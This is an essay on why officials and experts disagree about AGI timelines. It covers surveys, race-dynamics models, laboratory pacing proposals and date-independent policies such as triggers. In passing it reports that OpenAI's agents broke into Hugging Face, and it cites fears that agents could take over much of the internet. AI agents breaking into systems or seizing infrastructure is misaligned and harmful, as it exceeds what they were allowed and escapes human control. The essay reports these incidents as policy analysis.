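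Experience with AI accounts for some of the difference. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56 per cent expected it to manage at least seven of the survey's eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28 per cent of those who had never used it. The figure was 96 per cent among Anthropic staff, so regular users were still closer to people who had never used AI than to the staff.

Staff may have better evidence about the trend. They can often try unreleased models, and IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* quotes Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, as saying that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI. Employees who watch several generations of models improve could learn something about the rate of progress that outsiders cannot learn by testing the latest one. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company. The staff also had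 a financial interest. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that nearly all of the company's 5,300 employees were millionaires after its November share sale. By that headcount, only about a quarter of employees answered the survey.

The two samples also differ in ways that affect the headline figures. PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) explains that the adults came from an opt-in online panel and could answer "don't know", as 12 to 21 per cent did, depending on the question. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. The published percentages exclude the "don't know" answers. Including them would lower the share of adults expecting a Nobel-level discovery from 39 per cent to between 31 and 34 per cent.

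People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. An official who came to accept the staff's view of the trend would probably worry more about jobs without having to change her mind about economics. Her view of catastrophic risk might change less. The forecasters in METR's 2025 study still disagreed about that risk after assuming the same rate of progress.

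### When the same word means different things

Some of the gap between officials and experts may come from shifting definitions of AGI rather than real disagreement. Salvaggio describes a conversation in which the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former Biden White House adviser on AI, kept changing what they meant by the term. They began with a system that does basically anything a person can do at a computer, only better, and ended with systems that can replace people in mentally demanding jobs. Salvaggio says an automatic telephone switchboard could meet the latter standard.

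Suppose a defence official expects a laboratory to build human-level AI in 2035. He thinks the laboratory will need five more years to make it cheap enough to meet the LEAP panel's commercial test, and that most panellists will take another three years to agree that it qualifies. He would answer 2035 in the security survey and 2043 on the LEAP panel without contradicting himself.

That example produces half of the actual gap between the two surveys, but this share depends on the delays chosen for it. Definitions explain less well the gap between the security practitioners and the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed. The practitioners' "all domains" is about as demanding as the researchers' "every task", yet the practitioners' median date was ten years earlier. Asking the practitioners the LEAP question would show how much of the remaining difference comes from wording.

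### Planning for a one-in-ten chance

An official who accepts the experts' median date may still have good reason to act much sooner. Suppose an emergency planner thinks AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 and a 10 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2031. A $200 million emergency plan would prevent an average of $5 billion in damage if AGI arrives by the end of 2031, but would be out of date and worthless if it arrives later. The plan's expected benefit is $500 million, which is more than its price.

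Her expected benefit is 10 per cent of $5 billion, or $500 million, and the plan costs $200 million. The plan is worth buying if the chance of AGI by 2031 is above 4 per cent, the point at which the expected benefit equals the cost. Each row below is compatible with a median of 2050.

| Chance of AGI by the end of 2031 | Expected benefit of the plan | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100 million | −$100 million |
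| 4% | $200 million | 0 |
| 10% | $500 million | $300 million |
| 25% | $1.25 billion | $1.05 billion |

A distant median therefore does not prove that a security official is overreacting. Critics would have a better argument if they could show that the chance of early arrival is below 4 per cent, or that the same $200 million would do more good against a pandemic or an attack on the electricity grid. Officials cannot afford a plan against every danger that has a one-in-ten chance of occurring.

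This reasoning explains acting early better than it explains predicting an early date. The security practitioners could express their caution in their early estimate, yet their median best guess was still 2032. Some may have given a pessimistic best guess out of professional habit, but the published results don't show that they did.

### How quickly surveys go out of date

The researchers' answers were also older, which could explain part of the ten-year difference. The security practitioners began answering in April 2026, after 16 months of progress that the latest AI Impacts respondents had not seen. But the researchers' median estimate shifted earlier by only five years between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, and another shift of that size would close half the gap.

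Old data cannot explain why the practitioners disagreed with the LEAP panel, which answered at almost the same time.

Opinions can change within weeks. Morning Consult, which surveyed the American adults for Anthropic, put the same questions to another 7,613 people between 17 and 24 September. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39 to 44 per cent. With samples this large, chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. Between the two surveys, Amodei had published his call for a slowdown and AI safety had become a mainstream news story.

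Other answers barely changed. When Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into an economic model, the median forecast for American economic growth in 2030 was 5.4 per cent in August and 5.6 per cent in September. The public mood may therefore have changed more than people's detailed expectations, so an official who relies on the newest poll will not necessarily have a better forecast.

### Why an incident persuades where a forecast does not

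The column *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes AI as underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory. A legislator who judges AI by the chatbot on her phone sees only the underwhelming part. To act on the trajectory, she has to trust someone else's account of it, often one from a company with products to sell. A break-in by AI agents is much easier to act on, because she doesn't need a theory of AI progress to understand that it happened.

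Amodei's account of the past few years fits this explanation. He writes that in 2023 and 2024, people who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something like a new consumer app or a cryptocurrency, and few policymakers wanted to regulate it. He believes that Mythos, his company's model, settled whether AI matters to national security. He has an interest in presenting it as a turning point, but the timing of federal action, described in the previous section, supports his account.

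Lawmakers also learn from incidents what a law should cover. Amodei admits that even a willing Congress would have struggled to write good rules in 2023, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. Rules written too early might have burdened companies with pointless paperwork and missed the most serious risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. Now that the risks are clearer, Amodei wants binding rules like those for aircraft, with mandatory testing and a government power to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model.

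Some of the slowness that Amodei criticises came from a problem that he and other believers in rapid progress also faced. They expected powerful AI soon but still asked for mild laws.

California passed its disclosure law without a shock, and Trump refused to slow down even after Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in, so a shock is neither always necessary nor always enough to make officials act. There would be stronger evidence against the idea that shocks move officials more than forecasts do if legislators regularly passed strict AI laws after forecasts changed, with no incident in between.

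### What voters reward

Elected officials also have to consider what wins votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied whether American voters reward presidents for preparing for floods, storms and earthquakes or for helping people afterwards. They used records of disaster damage, federal spending and votes in more than 3,000 counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time, so that a county that always votes for one party could not distort the result, and allowed for national swings.

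When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The margin of error for the four-year figure runs from about $1.60 to $13. The estimate is also an average for the projects that the government chose to fund, and additional projects might prevent less damage per dollar. Despite these estimated returns, the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

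Healy and Malhotra found that voters ignored preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term. They found little support for the idea that voters are short-sighted, or that a later president gets the credit for projects such as flood walls. Voters seemed to respond to who received the money. Payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, won votes, but relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris did not.

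If voters treat AI in the same way, a politician will gain more from sending money to workers who have lost their jobs than from funding a testing body that protects everyone. Incidents may not change this, since in the disaster data more damage led to more relief spending but not, within the same three years, to more spending on preparation. After AI agents cause serious harm, Congress might compensate the victims but still do little to prevent further harm.

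Surveys give a much more favourable picture of voters. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69 per cent wanted the government to prioritise disaster prevention over relief and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Respondents also judged hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending on relief.

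Voters approved nine of the 11 state referendums on disaster prevention that Gilens and colleagues found, a slightly higher rate than for referendums in general. This suggests that people who tell pollsters they support prevention may also vote for it.

The two studies are compatible if voters value prevention but seldom hear about it. Survey respondents knew exactly what each governor had done, but real voters may never learn that the government strengthened a dam. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they could not test this explanation. Gilens and colleagues cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. If this explanation is right, politicians neglect prevention partly because they misjudge voters, and they could win votes by doing more of it and telling people.

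AI may already be visible enough for voters to respond to it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the swing against Republicans in November 2026. He also reports that 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. The disaster study would be a poor guide to AI if candidates who had supported AI safety laws did better than similar candidates who had opposed them, but Wiblin's guess does not establish that they did.

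### How long a willing legislature takes

Even legislators who expect AGI soon cannot act at once. Suppose that when the new Congress meets in January 2027, majorities in both chambers want to expand the federal testing body. If the money arrives on time at the start of the next financial year, on 1 October 2027, and the body needs one to three years to hire specialists and build tests, it will be ready between late 2028 and late 2030. That is before the security practitioners' median date of 2032, but after mid-2028, when Amodei's "year or two" from June 2026 ends.

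A separate law also needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get, and then the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Slow procedures have a purpose, though, and Amodei himself says governments are usually right not to use their powers hastily.

But procedure is a weaker excuse when nearly everyone agrees that a danger has arrived. In early 2020 Congress approved $8.3 billion in emergency money to fight the coronavirus within two weeks of the White House's request. Wiblin thinks some AI measures could win 70 to 90 votes in the Senate, such as a requirement that companies protect their models from theft by the Chinese government. If measures with that much support still fail to reach a vote in 2027, the likelier reasons will be that members do not consider the matter urgent or that their leaders have other priorities,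 not the filibuster or the veto.

### Telling a mistake from a reasonable difference

An official can reasonably disagree with experts if she would still disagree after studying their forecasts carefully. Leila would, because her plan depends on a one-in-ten chance that she and the experts both accept. A legislator can also reasonably wait to see what form a danger takes before writing detailed rules for it. Waiting stops being reasonable once there is less time left than the rules would take to prepare, or if the first clear sign of the danger could be the catastrophe itself.

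Other differences come from mistakes that one more fact would correct. An adviser may repeat a chief executive's date for AGI without allowing for the company's interests. A senator may find a chatbot disappointing and conclude that AGI must be far away. But Anthropic's staff and the public largely agree about what AI can do now and disagree about the trend, which she can learn little about from trying a chatbot.

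A president who funds relief over prevention may understand voters well. If so, he is serving his own interests at the public's expense, and a better forecast of AGI would not change his decision. Publicity for prevention might change it, if Gilens and colleagues are right about what voters want.

The security practitioners' median of 2032 is harder to judge. They may know things that the LEAP panel does not, they may have absorbed the laboratories' optimism, or they may have been thinking of an earlier event than the panel was. If they were asked the LEAP question and gave dates in the 2040s, most of the disagreement would be about definitions, but if they still said 2032, they would need to explain what the panel had missed.

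## When a near date leads to racing

The security practitioners expected AGI around 2032, yet almost as many favoured speed over safety as the reverse. The same forecast can lead some people to favour safety because they worry that AGI will arrive before the safety research, testing bodies and rules are ready, and others to favour speed because they worry that another company or country will build it first.

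A few measures both reduce risk and help a country stay ahead in the race. Better security at an AI laboratory makes its models harder for criminals to misuse and for a rival state to steal. More often the two aims conflict. A laboratory cannot use the same computing power for safety research and for making its next model more capable, and a law that delays a release slows the laboratory down in the race.

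### The argument for racing

The case for putting speed first has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI is near.
2. The first country to build it will gain a lasting advantage.
3. A rival will not slow down.
4. So speed matters more than precaution.

The best evidence for the first premise is that AI has started to speed up its own development. METR's researchers think AI's help explains much of the doubling in Anthropic's pace, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the LEAP experts' median date for AGI is 2050, even assuming that it comes this century. If they are right, a lead of a few months in 2027 is worth little, because the lead could pass from one developer to another many times before AGI arrives.

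The second premise also relies on AI that does AI research. Suppose two laboratories are six months apart when the leader's AI doubles the speed of its research. By the time the rival gets the same help, the leader has done work that would previously have taken a year. But the rival still reaches each level six months after the leader, so the advantage lasts only if the leader does something decisive in that time. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal lead in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant.

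The third premise is plausible because neither country can see inside the other's laboratories to easily check a promise to slow down. The objection is that China's pace depends partly on America's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its laboratories could not follow American ones. Chinese laboratories learn from American models' outputs and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American laboratories held each new model back for another six months, Chinese ones would have to wait roughly six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

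The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which wants America to compete harder, also found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. But withholding models from release would achieve less if China could steal them first, and Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already doing so.

Even if all three premises are true, reaching the conclusion also requires comparing the harm of coming second with the harm of a catastrophe that haste makes more likely. Most people would expect the risk of a big enough catastrophe to make both sides careful.

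### A model in which both states deploy too early

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. In his model, two states are each able to deploy AGI, and more years of safety research make it safer:

chance that AGI is safe = 1 − *e*^(−*λt*)

Here *t* is the number of years of research before deployment and *λ* is how quickly the research works. The state that deploys first pays a cost *I*. If the AGI is safe, that state wins a prize *V* and the other gets nothing. If it is unsafe, each state loses *D*.

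Suppose *λ* is 0.1, the cost is $1 trillion, the prize is $10 trillion, and a catastrophe would cost each state $20 trillion. If AGI is ready in five years, it has a 39 per cent chance of being safe. The state that deploys it can expect

0.39 × 10 − 0.61 × 20 − 1 = −$9.2 trillion.

If its rival deploys, its expected payoff is −0.61 × 20, or −$12.1 trillion. Deploying is a terrible bet, but it loses less than letting the rival deploy, so each state tries to go first. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out when the state compares them. Doubling *D* would therefore make both outcomes much worse without changing the choice. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes for which a state deploys despite an expected loss.

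The table shows how large the prize must be before deployment makes sense by three different standards.

| Years of safety research | Chance AGI is safe | Better than letting the rival deploy | Worth it for the state that deploys | Worth it for both states together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | $2.5 trillion | $33.4 trillion | $64.2 trillion |
| 10 | 63% | $1.6 trillion | $13.2 trillion | $24.9 trillion |
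| 20 | 86% | $1.2 trillion | $4.3 trillion | $7.4 trillion |

With a $10 trillion prize, the states race whether they have had five, ten or 20 years of research. After 20 years the race does no net harm on average, but after five or ten both states expect a loss. A nearer date therefore makes the race far more dangerous. It also makes racing slightly less tempting, because a hastily built AGI is less likely to work. With a $2 trillion prize, for example, a state would deploy after ten years of research but not after five. Raising the prize to $10 trillion is enough to start a race even after five years.

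Believing that one's own side is more careful strengthens the incentive to race. If a state thinks its AGI has a 39 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has 34 per cent, going first appears to save it 5 per cent of $20 trillion, or $1 trillion. That covers the whole cost, so the state would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan sees this reasoning in Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have each justified building advanced AI partly on the grounds that someone responsible needs to do it.

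The model's weak point is its account of waiting. It assumes the third premise, because a state that waits at year five gets the outcome in which its rival deploys at year five. Suppose instead that both might wait until year 20 and then have an even chance of going first. Each could then expect to gain about $1.1 trillion, ignoring any discount for delay. At year five, a state would do better to wait if it saw more than a 22 per cent chance that its rival would wait too. If the catastrophe were five times as costly, a 6 per cent chance would be enough. A larger catastrophe therefore does encourage caution when both states could wait, but the rival would have to keep its word for 15 years while the gain from going first rose from $2.9 trillion to $7.6 trillion.

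Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a similar result in a 2025 RAND model, in which both sides can stick to safe development if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the first mover's gain. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his describes a race already under way.

Tan proposes changing the payoffs. Guaranteeing the loser 48 per cent of the prize would remove the suicide region in the five-year example, and 42 per cent would remove it in the 20-year example. Another option is a deposit that the first state forfeits if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice *D*, or $40 trillion here. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much but argues that a smaller deposit would still discourage haste.

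### Competition with China in Congress

The analysis described earlier listed 21 members of Congress as taking AGI seriously. Five of them, all Republicans, expressed no worry except losing to China. One, Representative Nancy Mace, said that if America falls behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Another, Senator Pete Ricketts, suggested that AGI might be the finish line of the race.

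Representative Bruce Westerman, also a Republican, said humankind might have been better off never discovering AI, but it was too late, and the question now was who would win. He apparently accepts that AI is dangerous but supports racing because he also accepts the third premise. Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, also speaks often about China, so one legislator can feel both kinds of urgency.

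The clearest official call to race came in November 2024. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress, approved the report. The recommendation included multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a defence rating that would give the project's supplies national priority. It gives no date for AGI, and neither of these measures concerns safety.

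Three months later, Axios (2025) interviewed two commissioners about the plan and described a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China with little AI regulation. Congress does not appear to have created the programme. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, two commissioners discuss the next annual report, focusing mainly on supply chains, economic statecraft and quantum software. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI, from chips to models. These topics do not show whether the commission still wants a national AGI project.

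In October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, whose members include the vice-president and the Treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The membership suggests that the White House sees AI as a matter of security and economic power, but the group could work on preparing for AI's risks, racing to develop it, or both.

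Much of the concern about China does not depend on AGI. The House Homeland Security Committee's November 2026 report compares Chinese AI models to equipment from the telecoms company Huawei. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to pay to remove it. The committee wants an American alternative to the Chinese models that anyone can download and run, and it could want that even if AGI were 50 years away. Congressional talk of a race is therefore weak evidence that expecting AGI soon makes politicians want to race.

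### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast that AGI is near can make it arrive sooner. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. Suppose AGI requires 100 units of research and companies do ten a year, so it is ten years away. If a popular forecast of five years persuades investors to fund twice as much research each year, AGI will arrive in five years because people believed the forecast.

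Something like this happened with computer chips. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate, and the industry planned around that trend. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind competitors if they didn't match the trend.

Forecasts can also delay AGI. If the same five-year forecast frightens a government into requiring long safety tests, AGI might take 12 years. Critics will then call the forecaster an alarmist, though the warning may have been useful because it led to the tests.

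Beliefs about the rival have a similar effect. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that Americans keep describing China as catching up, although evaluations have consistently placed its models behind over the past year. Qian thinks they mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. If this mistake leads American laboratories to hurry, Chinese laboratories will have a real reason to hurry too. A publicly announced Manhattan Project for AGI would probably do the same.

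### Laboratory leaders who want to slow down

The heads of the leading laboratories now use near dates to argue for restraint. According to Business Today, Demis Hassabis wrote in July 2026 that AGI was "a few short years away" and proposed a US-led body to test advanced models. The companies would fund the body, but it would be independent of them. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that the leading developers might agree to cap how fast AI capability grows each year.

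*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capability grows: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that researchers can now do so and would make good use of an extra year or two.

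Tan's model predicts that a limited disaster will not slow a race, because the disaster only raises people's estimate of *D*. Amodei's reaction to the break-in is some evidence against this prediction, at least for competition between companies. It is weaker evidence about states, since Trump still refused to slow down.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would coordinate their pace, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes more detailed rules that Amodei proposed on 30 November. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Regulators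 could also block models that pass set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

OpenAI's leaders made a similar proposal on the same day, building on an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He had warned that AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Pachocki wanted companies to agree on limits, based partly on how well a model predicts text, and not to cross them until researchers could monitor AI better. He did not say where the first limit should be. OpenAI had paused its most capable models in September and cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. In effect, the company denied the second premise, at least for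 companies, when it rejected "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner", as quoted in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

Amodei has not given up the racing argument entirely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt to AI development partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. In his first essay, he treats the American lead as a limit on how much democracies can slow down. He puts that lead at six to 12 months at most, so Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by six weeks would use up 12 to 23 per cent of it if China kept its pace. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that the lead would shrink by less than this, because Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. Qian doubts that any lead will feel large enough. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead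 America needed to be before it could slow down, none had a clear answer.

Critics also question whether the laboratories are really slowing down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original training date or the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety also encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence. Outside evaluators with enough access could address the first problem by confirming a delay, but the second would remain even if every delay were genuine.

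The proposals depend most on whether China would respond in kind, and there is little evidence either way. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline does not commit either country to wait, but in the example above, waiting was the better choice for a state even if there was only a 22 per cent chance that its rival would hold back.

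## How to prepare when the date is disputed

Officials who expect AGI in 2032 and those who expect it in 2050 are unlikely to agree on a date before they have to write a budget. In a 2026 RAND study, Sarma and colleagues argue that they don't need to. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, because it is plausible and would be disastrous. Sarma and colleagues want governments to use AGI forecasts similarly, to choose which futures to plan for rather than to find the correct year.

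### The costs of preparing too early and too late

If AI transforms society in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may release dangerous models without safeguards while governments improvise rules. If the transformation comes in 2050 and governments began preparing in the 2020s, they will have paid early for testing, monitoring and technical staff that they could have used anyway. Many people conclude that preparing too early is safer than preparing too late.

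Sarma and colleagues point out that the harms of haste are harder to see. Large companies can comply with rules more easily than start-ups can, restrictions on open models may concentrate power in a few laboratories, and nobody can measure how much research a premature rule discouraged. The argument for preparing early can also justify almost any expense, since a large enough catastrophe makes every precaution look worthwhile.

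They therefore sort policies by how much each one depends on the date. Some are worth having whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from a different kind of technology. These include technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international talks. Others make sense only on a particular timeline, such as strict safety requirements today if AGI is near, or a wait-and-see approach to jobs if it isn't. Officials can still adopt these policies, but they should state openly which timeline they are assuming and decide in advance when to reconsider it.

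Sarma and colleagues also count support for American AI research and computing infrastructure among the policies that don't depend on the date. But someone who expects AGI in 2028 and doubts that anyone can control it would not want the government to help it arrive sooner.

### A break-even sum

A version of the earlier cost-benefit sum shows how much a particular measure depends on the date. Acting now is worthwhile if

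*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

where *C* is the cost of acting now, *p* is the chance that AGI arrives before the measure could otherwise be ready, *L* is the expected loss if AGI arrives without the measure, and *e* is the fraction of that loss the measure averts.

Ruth and Henrik, the invented forecasters who share a median of 2045, can act at the start of 2027 or wait five years to see who is right. Ruth puts the chance that AGI arrives in those five years at 25 per cent, and Henrik puts it at 2 per cent. Both estimate *L* at $10 trillion, based on a one in ten chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe.

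They consider two measures. The first would fund the federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at $84 million a year, the minimum that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends. The second would make companies delay the release of every major new model by six months, at an assumed cost of $10 billion a year. Suppose the testing body averts 0.5 per cent of the loss and the delay averts 5 per cent.

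| Measure | Cost over five years | Benefit on Ruth's timeline | Benefit on Henrik's timeline | Break-even chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing body | $0.42 billion | $12.5 billion | $1 billion | 0.84% |
| Release delay | $50 billion | $125 billion | $10 billion | 10% |

The testing body is worth funding on both Ruth's and Henrik's timelines, so they can fund it without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. The release delay is justified only on Ruth's timeline. Other measures are justified only on a long timeline, such as the ten-year research programme that Felix paid for and Dora didn't.

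The testing body would take a year or more to build, so it would come too late in some of the early-arrival scenarios that Ruth fears. Even if it came too late in half of them, its benefit on her timeline would be over $6 billion. The result depends more on how dangerous AGI is. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent instead of 10, the benefit on Henrik's timeline falls to $100 million and the testing body is no longer worth its cost. So even when a measure is worth its cost on both timelines, people who disagree about the danger may disagree about whether to adopt it.

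Some analysts avoid probabilities and compare policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best available choice. RAND's *Managing AI's Economic Future* uses regret as one of several measures to compare 81 combinations of incentives for and against automation across thousands of scenarios. Used alone, regret would lead Henrik to adopt the release delay. If he adopts it and AGI doesn't arrive within five years, his regret is the $50 billion wasted. If he doesn't adopt it and AGI does arrive, his regret is a net loss of $450 billion. The delay carries the smaller regret, even though he thinks there is a 98 per cent chance that it will be wasted. Comparing the costs of error without including *p* can justify almost anything.

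A few measures pay for themselves even when *p* is zero. The Institute for Progress proposes spending $80 million a year on an early-warning system for new pathogens, using samples from travellers, wastewater and clinics. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a natural pandemic that would cost $10 trillion, and the system would reduce that cost by 0.1 per cent. The system would then be worth $100 million a year, even if AI added nothing to the risk of a pandemic.

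### Safeguards for any date

Google DeepMind applies a similar idea to technical research. Shah and colleagues want "anytime" safeguards that developers can add quickly, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its users and restricting access to vetted users. They define a short timeline as AI matching the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks before 2030.

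Some plans for preparing do not try to predict when AGI will arrive, because credible forecasts vary so much. In 2020, one well-known model, based on estimates of the human brain's computing power, gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI. Its creator moved the median to 2040 two years later. Another method, which ignored the technical details, gave AGI an 8 per cent chance of arriving by 2036.

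The approach depends more on what kind of AI arrives than on when it arrives. Shah and colleagues assume that developers will keep using roughly today's methods and that AI's abilities will not make huge, sudden jumps. If progress stalls, the safeguards will be less useful but also less needed. If a different method replaces today's, many of the plans will no longer be appropriate. Such a change becomes more likely the longer AGI takes, so the safeguards suit an early arrival better than a late one. Somebody else would have to fund the slower foundational research that Shah and colleagues leave out.

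### Twenty-three recommendations

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop the tools to pace automated AI research. The Institute for Progress replied in August with 23 recommendations. It found good evidence that companies were automating more of their research, but much less evidence about how far this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It therefore looked for measures that meet five criteria:

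1. They target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
2. They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous.
4. They do not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. They do not create a regulator that people are likely to misuse.

The third criterion does most to make the date matter less. Stronger cybersecurity meets it easily, because hackers already use AI.

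Several recommendations concern verification, or how rivals could check whether the others are keeping an agreement. A device in a data centre might measure electricity use to infer what kind of work the chips are doing, or an inspector might rerun a small sample of the computations. Even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on this. Without better tools, governments that wanted to slow one dangerous kind of research might have to inspect data centres on a large scale or shut them down. The institute proposes prizes, shared hardware for experiments and a trial data centre. A good cluster for building prototypes would be cheap for something that could make a treaty possible, at perhaps tens of millions of dollars.

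In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, Fist, Khan and colleagues admit they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its disadvantages. They want to prepare anyway, because their preferred way of pacing will be impossible without preparation.

Not all of the 23 are low-regret for everybody. Two would help America build more power supplies and data centres, partly to preserve its lead over China. For someone who thinks AGI is close and uncontrollable, these two fail the third criterion.

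### Triggers that people can agree on now

A trigger is an observable event, agreed in advance, that starts or strengthens a measure, so nobody has to predict when the event will happen. AI companies already use triggers, called "if-then commitments", in their safety policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model that could meaningfully help novices make and use chemical or biological weapons. If tests find that ability, the developer tightens security, restricts the model and monitors its use in real time.

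A trigger can make the release delay acceptable to Henrik. Suppose the delay starts only when AI reaches an agreed level of ability, and then lasts a year. Henrik thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the delay starts within five years, including some false alarms, so his expected cost falls from $50 billion to $0.5 billion. If the trigger always fires in time, he still gets the full $10 billion benefit. Even if it fires too late half the time, his expected benefit is $5 billion, ten times the cost. Ruth thinks the trigger has a 40 per cent chance of firing, so she expects to pay $4 billion for a benefit of up to $125 billion. Both can therefore accept the same rule, even though they disagree about when it will apply.

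Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering plans that assume a long timeline if AI either completes, without help, software projects lasting several weeks or substantially automates more than half of AI research. The Institute for Progress thinks such thresholds could help opposing camps compromise, because they disagree partly about what AI will ever be able to do. A sceptic who believes that AI will never automate half of AI research gives up very little by agreeing to a rule that applies only if it does.

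A good trigger would change the minds of both camps. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) offers a way to look for one by asking forecasters what they would expect after various hypothetical test results. But the camps might agree that a threshold has been crossed and still disagree about the danger and what to do, so they also need to agree on a response when they choose the trigger.

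### How triggers fail

People may notice too late that a threshold has been crossed. Suppose AI begins to do half of AI research in January 2029, evaluators confirm it in April, and companies and officials argue about the result until July. If the government then needs 18 months to build a testing body, the body will not be ready until January 2031, too late for a dangerous system that arrives in January 2030. If the body already existed, the government could respond in July 2029.

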